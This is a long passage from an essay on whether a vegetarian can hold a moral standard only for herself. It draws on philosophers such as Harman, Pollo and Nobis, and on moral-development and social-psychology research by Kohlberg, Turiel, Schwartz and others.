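5. Someone who looks for faults in good people deadens the feeling, and someone who compares herself with worse people becomes satisfied with herself as she is.

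A vegetarian who notes how many people in a restaurant are eating steak may come to think too highly of herself. Her brother may do the same if he responds to her vegetarianism by pointing out that her shoes are leather.

Dean thinks research in social psychology supports much of this. People tend to rate themselves as better than average, and they sometimes resent those who seem morally superior and question their motives. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people who watched films about heroes and altruists reported warm feelings in the chest and a wish to become better, though they didn't seem any more likely to sign up for volunteer work. But Dean knows of no study of whether comparing yourself with morally worse people makes you less likely to improve, which is the claim the vegetarian most needs to support.

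Even if the argument is correct, it concerns people's characters and not their actions. Dean points out that Kant thought ordinary people could tell well enough whether an act was permissible, and that we shouldn't help others do wrong. The vegetarian can therefore refuse to think of her brother as a bad person. But if she thinks it is wrong to buy pork for dinner, she still has to think he does wrong when he buys it, and she may have to stop cooking it for him.

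*Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist* suggests a more practical reason for restraint. It argues that buying meat is unjustified because the interests of farmed animals outweigh ours in eating them, but that putting a lot of effort into correcting this mistake may be a bigger mistake, since the same effort could do more good elsewhere. A vegetarian who agreed might reasonably spend her evenings raising money for charity instead of arguing with her brother about meat, though her standard would still apply to him.

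### Being unsure

A vegetarian who isn't certain that eating meat is wrong may give it up as a precaution. On a simple way of weighing the risk, she should abstain if the probability she gives to its being seriously wrong, multiplied by how bad it would be if it were, is greater than the sacrifice of abstaining. If she puts the probability at one in five, she should abstain as long as the wrong would be more than five times as bad as the sacrifice.

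As a similar precaution, Huemer's vegan avoids meat from farms that an animal welfare organization has certified as humane. The vegan is sure that it is wrong to buy from factory farms, but doesn't know whether it is wrong to buy meat from certified humane farms.

The calculation does not depend on who is eating. If her brother has the same evidence and would find abstaining no harder, he should take the same precaution. However, he may have thought about the question just as carefully and put the probability at one in a hundred. If she considers his estimate no less reasonable than hers, she can say that they are both acting sensibly given what they believe.

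This excuses her brother, but it doesn't exempt him. She also has to be unsure about her own case. Someone who is certain that *she* must not eat pork, and becomes uncertain only when she considers her brother, still has to explain why his case is more doubtful.

### Different circumstances

Deane Curtin, an ecofeminist philosopher, defends a vegetarianism that takes people's situations into account. In *Contextual Moral Vegetarianism* (1991), he contrasts a rights-based approach, which treats all sentient beings alike, with an ethic of care, which responds to particular contexts. He says he would kill an animal to feed his son if his son were starving, and he doesn't condemn people for eating meat where it is too cold to grow crops. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Philosophy Comes to Dinner*, an anthology on the ethics of eating, Christina Van Dyke also rejects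 a single dietary ideal for everyone. She worries that veganism may reinforce the pressure on women to monitor everything they eat.

None of this exempts the brother, since Curtin himself thinks that the case for vegetarianism is strongest for well-off people in rich countries.

The vegetarian might argue from the ethic of care that our duties arise from caring about particular others, so she has duties to pigs because she cares about them, and her brother has none because he doesn't. *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare* (Engster, 2020) discusses an objection by the American philosopher Tom Regan, who asked what an ethic of care could offer to make people consider individuals outside the circle of those they already value. The vegetarian's argument would make her standard personal, but it would also imply that a man who cares only about his own family owes nothing to strangers, which few people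 who defend an ethic of care would accept.

### Good but not required

The vegetarian could instead say that abstaining is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. The blog post *Veganism is Virtuous, but not Obligatory* compares it to building free houses for the homeless. It argues that anyone who thinks we have a duty to abstain from animal products must also accept much more extreme duties, which nearly all vegans fail to fulfil.

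Huemer's vegan has a fairly good reply to this kind of argument. We could hardly drive or even walk without killing some insects, so avoiding all harm to them would require a far greater sacrifice than giving up meat. Insects are also much less likely than pigs to feel pain. We can therefore have a duty to avoid causing serious suffering when this takes little sacrifice, without having a duty to avoid every harm however great the sacrifice.

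The comparison with building houses is also doubtful, because someone who builds a house for a stranger is helping him, while someone who avoids pork is trying not to contribute to harm. We usually think that helping strangers is optional beyond a certain point, but that not harming them is a duty rather than an act of generosity.

Some philosophers who take the harm seriously still think it is permissible to eat meat. Shahar (2021), in *Why It's OK to Eat Meat*, shares vegetarians' concerns about what the meat industry does to animals, workers and the environment, but argues that an ethical person can eat even ordinary supermarket meat. If Shahar is right, the vegetarian's brother does nothing wrong by eating a steak. But she would do nothing wrong by eating one either, so she would have to give up her belief that she mustn't eat meat.

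### Permissible moral mistakes

Elizabeth Harman offers vegetarians a position stronger than "it would be nice not to eat meat" and weaker than "it would be wrong to eat meat". In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes* (2016), she defines a moral mistake as something a person ought not to do, all things considered, for moral reasons. She argues that some moral mistakes are morally permissible, though philosophers have commonly assumed that all of them are wrong.

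Her main example is Amanda, a professor. At eleven at night, a struggling student emails Amanda the third draft of a paper due at noon the next day. She has already commented on the first two, but he is close to a breakthrough, and he will lose his scholarship if he fails the class. Reading the new draft would take half an hour. Amanda is tired and knows that she isn't obliged to read it, but after thinking about it she concludes that she should. Harman claims that Amanda could be right on both points. If so, going to bed without reading it would be a mistake for moral reasons, but it wouldn't be morally wrong.

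Amanda is choosing whether to help someone, whereas the vegetarian is concerned about harm. Harman thinks that permissible mistakes can also involve reasons that normally constrain us, such as promises. Cara has promised to meet a nervous flier at the airport, but her car breaks down, and having it fixed in time would cost an extra $100. This unexpected cost frees her from the obligation, but Harman thinks that perhaps she should still go because she promised.

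Harman uses her idea of a permissible moral mistake to explain how many vegetarians behave. They strictly avoid meat for moral reasons, yet they eat with people who are eating it, go to restaurants that serve it, and say nothing. This would be puzzling if they thought their friends were doing wrong, since it isn't generally fine to go along with wrongdoing. *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake* (Emmerich and Gordjin, 2018) discusses Harman's puzzle and raises the question of splitting the bill. The vegetarian's meal is usually cheaper, so by paying an equal share she helps to buy her friends' meat. Her behaviour makes sense if she believes eating meat is a mistake but a permissible one.

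The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders whether this means that most moral vegetarians are mistaken about their own beliefs, since many would say that eating meat is wrong. Harman claims only that the concept makes the explanation available, and doesn't expect everyone to find it the best one. There are certainly others. People also eat with friends who cheat on their taxes. Most of them don't think the cheating is permissible, but they like their friends and doubt that a lecture would help.

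If the vegetarian holds Harman's view, she can consistently say that her brother does nothing wrong, but she can't say that her standard applies only to her. If eating pork is a moral mistake, he ought not to do it, all things considered, for the same reason she ought not to. Harman adds that if eating meat is such a mistake, people who say only that it would be better to refrain understate the failing.

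Even on Harman's view, someone who buys pork may deserve blame. Amanda would deserve criticism for going to bed but not blame, because she would only have failed to do something good. But some permissible acts are bad, such as demanding immediate repayment from a friend who is short of money when you could easily wait. Harman thinks that people who knowingly do such things typically deserve some blame, though not for acting wrongly. If buying pork contributes to harm, it seems closer to demanding the money than to going to bed.

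It is also unclear why buying pork would be permissible. An unexpected bill released Cara from her promise, and Amanda was exhausted, but the brother would give up very little by ordering the mushroom risotto. Harman's category is coherent and describes some vegetarians' attitudes well. Still, someone who puts eating meat into it needs to explain why animal suffering isn't enough to create an obligation.

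### Shaping one's own character

In *Going Veg*, the Italian philosopher Simone Pollo (2017) treats vegetarianism as a way of forming one's own character, "above all a form of responsibility towards myself". He thinks obligation is the wrong place to start. He borrows from Michel Foucault's work on ancient philosophy the idea of "care of the self", in which people examine habits they have merely inherited and try to change them through discipline.

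Pollo describes a dinner where the host has cooked ten steaks, one for himself and one for each of his nine guests. A friend brings you along uninvited. The host cuts off about a tenth of his steak for you and asks everyone else to do the same, so you end up with a meal like theirs. No animal has died on your account, and it is hard to say that eating would violate any animal's rights. Yet a vegetarian would probably still refuse, and Pollo thinks she would explain that food obtained through suffering isn't part of the life she wants to lead.

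The example shows that vegetarians can have a reason for abstaining besides preventing harm, but not that this reason should always outweigh others. Practical Ethics' *Why Vegetarians Should Be Prepared to Bend Their Own Rules* (2017) considers a guest who overcomes her disgust and eats the chop she is served out of politeness to her host. If vegetarianism is a matter of character, she might reasonably decide that kindness to the host is part of good character too.

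Pollo's view also allows people to practise vegetarianism in different ways. If vegetarianism were an obligation derived from a general theory, he says, everyone would have to practise it in the same way. As a form of self-development, it can include strict veganism, eating fish but no other animals, or eating meat only from free-range farms. R. M. Hare practised something like the last.

So the vegetarian can excuse a friend who still eats fish. Pollo leaves aside whether all these diets are equally right, but he distinguishes people who recognize that our relations with animals are a moral matter from people who deny it. If her brother has never thought about the pig, he is harder to excuse because he belongs to the second group.

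The reason for wanting this kind of character is also hard to apply only to oneself. Pollo quotes the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, who writes that she can't think of herself as compassionate while she is a party to the cruelty of factory farming, any more than she could think of herself as just while enjoying the products of slave labour. If that is true of her, it is presumably also true of the vegetarian's brother.

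### Refusing to take part

The comparison between eating pork and beating a dog assumes that what one person eats makes a difference to some animal. Many philosophers doubt this. Nobis (2002), in *Vegetarianism and Virtue*, calls the problem the "impotence of the individual". If everyone gave up meat, farms would stop raising animals for it, but the meat industry is so large that one person giving it up may not spare a single chicken. So even if we all ought to be vegetarians together, it might not follow that any particular person ought to be one regardless of what others do.

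A common reply appeals to small chances of large effects. Suppose a shop orders 100 chickens each time it has sold another 100. Each purchase then has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. Nobis doubts that real markets contain such thresholds. Budolfson, in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms*, also argues on empirical grounds that eating meat doesn't make the difference to animals that such arguments depend on.

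If they are right, the brother's steak harms no animal, which should make it easier to excuse him. But then the vegetarian's abstention spares no animal either, so she needs another reason for it. Nobis discusses Jordan Curnutt's example of someone who wants to buy a lamp made from the remains of people murdered in a concentration camp. The purchase would harm nobody now, but it still seems wrong. Nobis therefore tries to justify the principle that we shouldn't support very bad practices, even symbolically, when we can easily avoid it.

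Nobis addresses his argument to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He argues that people who are compassionate, sensitive to cruelty and consistent in their values tend to do more good over their lives, and that such people would give up meat. He admits that the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. He calls his conclusion "personal" vegetarianism, but he means that each of us ought to abstain, whatever others do. He exempts only people without nutritious alternatives, so his conclusion applies to the brother too.

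The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews prefers an argument from integrity, which better suits a vegetarian who doesn't judge others. An activist might spend the day picketing the state capitol on behalf of farm animals, then eat a cheeseburger in an "Animals Are Our Friends" T-shirt. Even if the cheeseburger harms no animal, eating it doesn't fit with what she is trying to achieve. This reason to refuse meat depends on a person's own aims, so a vegetarian who campaigns against factory farms can have it even if her brother, who has other aims, doesn't.

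Her standard would then be personal in scope, like a vow. But to rely on integrity alone, she has to believe that her brother's steak makes no difference to any animal, since otherwise the harm would again count against eating it. And because she thinks factory farms are cruel, she may well believe that everybody ought to help end them. She could excuse his dinner and still think he does wrong if he won't sign her petition.

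## Where do theories of moral development place such values?

Psychologists who study how children develop moral views must first decide which views count as moral. The most influential of them took their criteria from Kant and his modern successors, so they expected a moral standard to apply to everybody. The vegetarian's standard therefore had no obvious place in their theories, even though she may hold it as firmly as anyone holds a moral view.

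### Kohlberg's stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed 75 boys, aged 10 to 16 at the start, and went back to them every three years. He gave them moral dilemmas and scored the reasons for their answers rather than the answers themselves. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the money. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should steal the drug.

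Kohlberg (1968), in *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, sorted such reasons into six stages. Young children think mainly about punishment, then about what they can get in return. Later they care about other people's approval, then about law and order. Some adults reach stage 5 and see rules as a contract that a society can revise, and a few reach stage 6 and reason from universal principles of justice. A boy named Richard said at 16 that life was sacred because it came from God. At 24 he said a human life takes precedence over any other value, "whoever it is". Kohlberg placed the second answer at stage 6, where people use words like "duty" in a way that implies universality.

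In his 1971 talk *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg defined a moral principle as a rule of choosing that we want all people to adopt in all situations. The vegetarian's rule might meet this definition, since she would be glad if her brother gave up meat. But Kohlberg also held that a moral obligation is an obligation to respect someone else's right or claim, so if a pig has a claim not to be eaten, her brother is obliged to respect it too.

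A high-school senior called Bob told Kohlberg that he would steal the drug himself, but couldn't say that this was right or that everyone should do it. Kohlberg thought Bob was confusing the fact that people have different values with the claim that no values are justified for everyone. This seems fair to Bob, who had also said that it was all relative, but not to a vegetarian who speaks this way only about meat and thinks that murder is wrong for everyone.

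Kohlberg's own son was also a vegetarian for a time. When he was four, he refused to eat meat for six months because it was bad to kill animals, and his parents couldn't argue him out of it. One night Kohlberg read him a description of a seal hunt from a book about Inuit life. The boy was furious and said there was one kind of meat he would eat, the meat of the hunters. His morality was not personal, because he condemned others for killing animals.

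At stage 5, a person regards anything her society hasn't settled by law or agreement, which could include eating meat, as a matter of personal values and opinion. Stage 6 has less room for such values. According to *Moral Development Theory* (Campbell and Christopher, 1996), Kohlberg came to think that everyone at that stage would agree that Heinz had a duty to steal the drug, and would have the same duty if his worst enemy needed it. So nobody at stage 6 could say, "I would have to steal it, but you needn't." Stage 6 turned out to be so rare that Kohlberg's group dropped it from their scoring, but he went on defining the other stages as progress towards it.

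*From Substages to Moral Types and Beyond* describes an attempt to measure prescriptivity and universality separately by asking 348 German adolescents in grades 9 and 12 two standard questions from Kohlberg's interview. Both features predicted how ready the adolescents were to take moral responsibility in political action, and both became more common over three years. If the two can be measured separately, a person could score high on prescriptivity and low on universality, as the vegetarian presumably would about meat. But the researchers counted both as criteria of autonomous moral judgment, so by their measure she would be only partway to it.

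Campbell and Christopher think Kohlberg's Kantian assumptions made his subject too narrow. His dilemmas were about rights and legal justice, not about being honest with oneself or thinking for oneself when everyone else agrees. Kohlberg and his colleagues also quoted William Frankena with approval. The vegetarian meets Frankena's two formal conditions for having a morality, but the quoted passage is about "the moral point of view", which a person takes only if she is willing to universalize her judgments.

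Campbell and Christopher prefer an Aristotelian approach, in which morality is mainly about how to live one's own life, and different values can suit different people. This would accommodate a woman who gave up meat because a plain diet suits her contemplative nature. James Rest, a follower of Kohlberg, studied duties to others separately for a practical reason. He saw no evidence that people think about these duties in the same way as they think about their other values. This is a reasonable way to divide research, but it makes it hard to classify a vegetarian who applies her standard only to herself even though it concerns how to treat animals.

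### Moral, conventional and personal

Kohlberg believed that children begin by confusing morality with convention and separate them only late, if at all. Elliot Turiel argued that they tell them apart from early on. With Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others, he developed social domain theory, which divides social judgments into three main domains:

- The moral domain concerns other people's welfare, rights and fair treatment. Hitting belongs here.
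- The conventional domain concerns customs that help a group to run smoothly but could have been different, such as what to wear to school.
- The personal domain concerns matters that people see as their own choice, such as whom to have as a friend.

Turiel and his colleagues also recognize prudential rules, which protect a person from harming herself. A woman who gives up meat to lower her cholesterol is following one.

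To find out where someone places an act, an interviewer asks several questions. Is the act wrong? Would it be wrong if there were no rule against it? Would it be wrong if a teacher or another authority allowed it? Would it be wrong in another country with different customs? Or is it the person's own business? The table gives typical answers for three acts, and those of a vegetarian with a personal morality.

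| | Hitting | Wearing pyjamas to school | Choosing a friend | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without a rule? | Yes | No | No | Yes for her, no for her brother |
| Wrong if an authority allows it? | Yes | No | No | Yes for her, no for her brother |
| Wrong in another country? | Yes | No | No | Yes for her, no for the people there |
| The person's own business? | No | No | Yes | Yes for her brother, less clear for her |

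In their encyclopedia entry *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults had given permission. Because the children appeal to the harm rather than to a teacher's authority, Dahl and Srinivasan conclude that children this age already have a moral sense of their own.

The interviewer varies the rule, the authority and the country, but usually not the person who acts. The domain to which a vegetarian's view of eating meat is assigned therefore depends on whose meal the interviewer asks about. Asked whether Maria may eat a hamburger, the vegetarian will say that it is up to Maria, and the interviewer will place eating meat in the personal domain, along with choices of friends and haircuts. Asked whether she may eat one herself, the vegetarian will say that it would be wrong whatever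 the rules are, and the interviewer will place it in the moral domain.

None of Turiel's domains fits the vegetarian's view. It isn't moral in his sense, because he requires moral rules to be impersonal, a requirement he took from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Campbell and Christopher note that he classes standards for one's own behaviour as prudential or personal, and so as nonmoral. But personal choices bind nobody, including the person choosing. A man who shaves off his beard doesn't normally feel that he has done wrong, whereas the vegetarian thinks that she would do wrong by eating a sausage. Her view isn't a convention either, since she would refuse meat even where everyone served it.

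The original three domains sort acts by kind, so they don't easily accommodate someone who judges the same kind of act differently depending on who does it. Karen Hussar and Paul Harris later proposed dividing the moral domain to make room for vegetarian children who don't condemn others for eating meat. Social psychologists have a separate term, "personal norm", for a felt moral obligation to act in a certain way oneself.

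### Abortion and other disputed issues

Many people say that they could never have an abortion but that they don't judge women who do, much as the vegetarian talks about meat. In *Reasoning in the Personal and Moral Domains*, Smetana (1981) studied how adolescent and young adult women made decisions about abortion. Some reasoned about it as a moral question, because they thought it meant ending a human life, and others as a personal one, about their own bodies and futures. Women who saw it as a personal question mostly chose abortion, while those who saw it as a moral question mostly continued their pregnancies.

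So two people can put the same act in different domains, and this seems to affect what they do. But the woman who says "I could never, but I don't judge" would herself need to use both domains, putting abortion in the moral domain when she considers her own pregnancy and in the personal domain when she considers her friend's. If her reason is the life of the fetus, she faces the vegetarian's problem, because her friend's fetus is just as alive. If her reason is what motherhood means to her, she is more like someone with a personal ideal.

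Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991), in *Judging social issues*, asked high-school and university students about abortion, homosexuality and pornography, and compared the answers with judgments about killing and rape. The students generally thought killing and rape wrong whatever the law permitted, but their judgments of the other issues varied much more. Students who saw nothing wrong with an act tended to treat it as personal, but those who disapproved of it often gave answers that didn't fit the moral domain either. For example, some thought an act wrong but didn't want a law against it, or thought it acceptable in a country that allowed it.

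These mixed answers differ from personal moralities, though the two are easy to confuse. A student who thinks pornography is wrong but opposes a ban still applies her judgment to everyone. One who thinks an act is wrong here but acceptable abroad limits her judgment by country, so she would still condemn her next-door neighbour for it.

Turiel and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to people's different beliefs about the facts, such as when life begins. The vegetarian and her brother may differ in a similar way. Dahl and Srinivasan observe that people disagree about the moral standing of different creatures, so he may give pigs less moral weight than she does. This could explain why he puts pork in the personal domain, but not why *she* puts his pork there, since she thinks that pigs matter a good deal whoever is eating them.

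### Obligations that are nobody else's business

The question of whether something is a person's own business is also ambiguous. A "yes" could mean that she has no obligation, or that she has one but other people shouldn't interfere. The difference matters when people judge someone who has failed to help.

*Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States* (Miller, Bersoff and Harwood, 1990) compared the moral judgments of 400 Indian and American adults and children. Each participant considered hypothetical cases in which someone failed to help a person whose need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. The person who failed to help was the needy person's parent for a third of the participants, a friend for another third, and a stranger for the rest. The Indians tended to see a moral failure in every case. The Americans tended to see one only when a life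 was at stake, or when parents neglected a moderately serious need of their own child.

An act that Indians regard as a duty may therefore be a personal decision for Americans. This makes it hard to specify which acts belong in the personal domain in every culture. But it isn't evidence of personal morality, because an American who thinks that helping a stranger with a minor need is optional presumably thinks it is optional for herself too.

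To allow for obligations that others have no right to enforce, a psychologist would have to ask separately whether a person has an obligation that doesn't depend on any rule and whether other people may make her meet it. If the answer to both questions is yes, the case looks moral, and if the answer to both is no, it looks like a personal choice. School uniforms are a third case, since the pupil's only obligation comes from the rule but the school may enforce it. The fourth category consists of obligations that bind a person without any rule but that others may not enforce.

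This fourth category concerns whether others may pressure someone to meet an obligation, not who has the obligation, so it does not fit the vegetarian as well as it might seem to. If a man ought to drive a friend to hospital but nobody should pressure him about it, the same is presumably true of any friend with a car and a free afternoon. To find out whether someone's morality is personal, we would still have to ask her whether others in her position have the same obligation.

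### Rules for Hindus and rules for Muslims

*Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms* (Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that children limit the scope of serious rules. It reports interviews with 100 Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15 in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has a history of violence between the two groups. The children heard stories in which Hindu and Muslim characters broke Hindu rules, such as the ban on eating beef, or Muslim rules, such as the ban on worshipping idols. In other stories, a character hit someone. The children said whether each act was okay, and why.

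Of these children, 63 attended a school with both Hindu and Muslim pupils. Quartz's *Kids in India Might Be the Future of Religious Tolerance* reports that they objected in 67 percent of cases when a Hindu character broke a Hindu rule, but in only 9 percent when a Hindu broke a Muslim rule. The other 37, Hindu children at a mostly Hindu school, also expected each group to follow its own rules, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on having classmates of the other religion.

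The children excused outsiders from a religious rule, but their tolerance did not extend to hurting people. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds* (2018), 95 percent of them said it was not okay to hit people, and most thought hitting would be wrong even if religious authorities or a god permitted it.

The beef rule is especially close to the vegetarian's case. Hindus regard the cow as holy, presumably no matter who eats it. Yet most of the Hindu children thought that Muslims could eat beef, although the researchers had expected that they might well condemn anyone who did. The children exempted Muslims from the rule even though the apparent reason for it covers Muslims too, just as the vegetarian excuses her brother.

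But a rule for a group differs from a rule for one person. A Hindu child who thinks that Hindus mustn't eat beef will apply the rule to her cousins and to Hindus she has never met. Hare would have counted it as universal, since it names no individual and covers every Hindu. If Sidgwick asked her why Masood, a Muslim boy in one of the stories, may eat beef when she may not, she could give the reason that he is a Muslim, though we might doubt that it is good enough.

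To give this answer, the vegetarian would need to belong to a group comparable to a religious community, or to have made a vow. A rule only for vegetarians would exempt her brother, but people are vegetarians only because they don't eat meat. The rule would therefore forbid meat only to people who don't eat it, and anyone could escape it by eating meat. Members of a religious community have other things in common, such as their worship and history, and a Hindu who eats beef is normally still a Hindu.

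Researchers have begun to study these questions in more places. A laboratory at Bar-Ilan University in Israel investigates how children from religious Jewish and Muslim families work out which rules apply to them, which to others and which to everybody. It works with an international project, whose plans appear in *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior*, that will compare children's views of religious rules with their views of rules against harming people and about dress. Both the laboratory and the project study rules that communities share, so a child with a rule of her own would still be an unusual case.

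### Do morality and convention really divide?

Social domain theorists assume that when people see an act as a moral violation, they judge it wrong even if no rule forbids it, even if an authority permits it, and wherever it occurs. Critics deny that these three judgments go together.

Some of the critics' examples are customs that communities often treat as moral, even though they vary from place to place and could easily have been different. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, mentions religious dress, which some people think is morally required and others think harms society. Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory counts loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns alongside harm and fairness, so eating a forbidden food could be a moral wrong even if it hurt nobody.

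Other examples are harms that people excuse. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about an officer who had a sailor whipped. Many who condemned this on a modern ship accepted it on a ship three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and common. If a harmful act is wrong whatever the rules and customs are, the date shouldn't matter. A defender of Turiel could reply that people are judging a different act because they imagine the old ship differently, perhaps as a place where a captain had no gentler way to prevent a mutiny. This reply is plausible, but similar replies could explain away almost any awkward result.

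The dispute is still open. Dahl and Srinivasan's entry and Barrett's, published in the same encyclopedia on the same day in July 2026, disagree. Dahl and Srinivasan maintain that children distinguish morality from convention by preschool age. They cite a 2026 study by Yazdi and colleagues to support the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but allow that people differ about violence that defends someone's honour or that an authority orders. Barrett thinks that the boundary of the moral has not been settled, nor has the question of whether there are any moral universals. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* likewise describes a field whose members agreed about clear cases, such as the wrongness of intentional harm, but struggled to define the limits of their subject.

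If the critics are right, the vegetarian is less of an anomaly. Like a moral rule as social domain theorists describe it, her standard doesn't depend on any authority and would still apply to her in another country. It lacks only the feature of applying to other people. If a standard can have some of these features without the others, psychologists could describe hers accurately without first deciding whether to call it moral.

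If Turiel and his colleagues are right that the features of moral judgment normally go together, vegetarians who think eating meat is morally wrong for themselves but not for others should be rare. Some who say they hold this view may privately judge other people for eating meat. An interviewer could begin to check this by asking a vegetarian each question twice, once about her own dinner and once about her brother's.

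## Do psychologists' measures separate standards for oneself from standards for others?

In most of the questionnaires psychologists use to measure how strongly adults hold moral standards, respondents either answer questions about their own conduct or judge other people's, but don't do both for the same act. A vegetarian who holds her standard only for herself can therefore get the same score as one who silently condemns her brother for eating meat.

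### Personal norms

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the idea of a personal norm, a feeling of moral obligation, in the 1970s. He wanted to explain why some people help strangers, for example by donating bone marrow, when nobody would criticize them for refusing. In his theory, a person feels this obligation when she notices that someone will suffer if she does nothing and thinks she is partly responsible for preventing it. If she does nothing, she feels guilty even if nobody finds out. A social norm depends instead on what she believes other people expect of her.

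Researchers later used personal norms to study recycling, car use and diet. Verain and Dagevos (2022), in *Comparing meat abstainers with avid meat eaters and committed meat reducers*, report a survey of Dutch adults that included 198 vegetarians and vegans. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group averaged 5.49 for their personal norm against eating meat and 2.21 for the social norm, which covered whether their friends, family and colleagues wanted them to eat less meat or none. The 344 people who ate meat at dinner every day averaged 2.44 for their personal norm to eat less meat.

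Vegetarians feel a strong obligation that they don't get from the people around them, but this doesn't show that they typically have a personal morality. The social norm here is about what other people expect of the vegetarian, not what she expects of them. A vegetarian who thinks that all her meat-eating relatives do wrong would also report a strong personal norm and a weak social one.

The personal norm score doesn't distinguish personal from prescriptive morality either. Verain and Dagevos calculated it from two statements. One was that the person's own values made her "feel morally obliged" to eat no meat. Because this concerns only her own conduct, she can agree with it whether or not she thinks others have the same obligation, so a high score is compatible with either kind of morality. Most measures of personal norms have this flaw.

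The other statement was that it is important that "people in general" eat no meat. Averaging the two ratings hides the difference between a standard for oneself and a standard for others. A vegetarian who gave 7 to the statement about herself and 1 to the statement about people in general would score 4, the same as someone with no strong opinion about either.

The two statements did tend to go together. Verain and Dagevos report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.868, a measure of how consistently people answer the items on a scale. For two items whose answers are about equally spread out, alpha depends only on the correlation r between them:

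α = 2r / (1 + r)

An alpha of 0.868 implies a correlation of about 0.77, so people who felt obliged to avoid meat or eat less of it usually also thought it important that others do so.

This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that personal morality is common. Much of the correlation could come from the contrast between vegetarians and daily meat-eaters, who would mostly reject both statements. The correlation among vegetarians alone might be much lower. A vegetarian could also think it important for the climate that people in general give up meat without thinking that her brother does wrong by eating it.

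### Moral conviction

The American psychologist Linda Skitka studies the effects of holding an opinion as a moral conviction. She usually asks people how far their position on an issue, such as abortion, reflects their "core moral beliefs and convictions". This question measures how important the opinion is to them, but not whose conduct it covers. A vegetarian who gives the highest possible answer about eating meat might believe that nobody should eat it or only that she herself mustn't, since either could be a core moral belief.

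Skitka's theory says that people tend to experience their moral convictions as true for everyone. But she recommends leaving universality out of the basic measure, because researchers who included it couldn't then test whether moral convictions have this feature. This seems right, and it means that a high score for moral conviction doesn't show that someone applies their own standard to others.

People with strong moral convictions are often intolerant of those who disagree with them, but this does not necessarily show that their standards are prescriptive. Sidgwick distinguished between who must agree with a judgment and whom it applies to. The vegetarian could be quite intolerant of a cousin who calls her reasons for abstaining silly, and still not judge anybody for eating a steak.

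The reason someone gives for a moral value is often a better guide to whether she applies it to others than the strength of her conviction. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research in psychology and neuroscience, uses the example "I don't lie because lying is wrong." The speaker mentions only her own conduct, but her reason applies to everyone's. Likewise, a vegetarian who says she doesn't eat meat because eating meat is wrong implies, perhaps unintentionally, that other people shouldn't eat it either.

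### Levels of moralization

In 2010 the psychologists Benjamin Lovett and Alexander Jordan proposed that people can moralize the same matter at different levels. Their scheme separates holding oneself to a moral standard, judging other people by it, and condemning them publicly. It allows for a personal morality, since a vegetarian can hold herself to her standard without judging others by it. If she judged people who eat meat but didn't condemn them publicly, she would be one level higher.

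People sometimes condemn others for breaking a standard they don't hold themselves to, although the word "levels" suggests otherwise. A politician may denounce adultery in speeches while having an affair that doesn't trouble his conscience. It therefore seems safer to treat the levels as separate yes-or-no questions.

The questionnaire that Lovett and Jordan later developed with Scott Wiltermuth covers only judgments of others. In *Individual Differences in the Moralization of Everyday Life* (2012), they had 249 people rate 144 acts from 0 (not wrong at all) to 6 (very wrong), and kept 30 of the acts for the final scale. In a typical item, Josh, who is 50, "lies about his age in order to get senior discounts". Someone who thinks she must never lie about her age, but that Josh may, would give him a 0 and appear not to moralize lying about one's age at all.

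In another item, an 18-year-old woman breaks a vow of abstinence by having premarital sex. A participant might rate this as very wrong because she thinks premarital sex is wrong for everyone, or because she thinks it is wrong only for people who have vowed to abstain. Her rating would be the same in both cases, though only the first belief implies that premarital sex would also be wrong for the young woman's unmarried friends.

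Lovett and colleagues also describe some earlier questionnaires. In 2005 Lovett and Jordan asked people whether decisions such as sending a thank-you letter were moral issues or matters of personal preference. The vegetarian would have trouble choosing, because she thinks eating meat is a moral issue for her and a preference for her brother. In 1990 Shelton and McAdams asked people to predict whether they themselves would do things like join a march against world hunger, but not whether it would be wrong of them to stay at home.

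Other researchers have had to use rough substitutes. *Being good to look good* uses answers from more than 40,000 people in the European Social Survey. It treats how often people admit to certain transgressions as a sign of their standards for themselves, and how wrong they judge similar transgressions to be as a sign of their standards for others. But a vegetarian who eats bacon once a month may still hold herself to a very strict standard. And someone who judges tax-dodging to be wrong, without being told who is doing it, presumably thinks it would be wrong for her too.

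### Ordinary people's relativism

Research on whether ordinary people are relativists may come closer to measuring this distinction. *The moral universalism-relativism debate* (Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler, 2013) defines universalism partly as the view that "what is wrong for me here and now is also wrong for you". A vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong for her but not for others rejects that view about meat.

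Donelson Forsyth's well-known Ethics Position Questionnaire (1980) includes a statement that comes very close to describing a personal morality. It describes moral standards as simply personal rules for how a person should behave, which "are not to be applied in making judgments of others". The statement covers both one's own conduct and other people's, but it is about moral standards in general. A vegetarian who doesn't require others to give up meat, but thinks that murder is wrong for everyone, ought to disagree with it. The person most likely to agree is someone like Bob, the student who told Kohlberg that it was all relative.

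Asking about one issue at a time would help. Moss et al. (2025) note earlier evidence that people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. Their own research concerns what treating an issue as objective or relative signals about a person's tolerance, which makes questionnaires harder to interpret. A vegetarian who says of eating meat, "It's wrong for me, but it's up to you" may be trying to sound tolerant rather than reporting whom she thinks her standard applies to.

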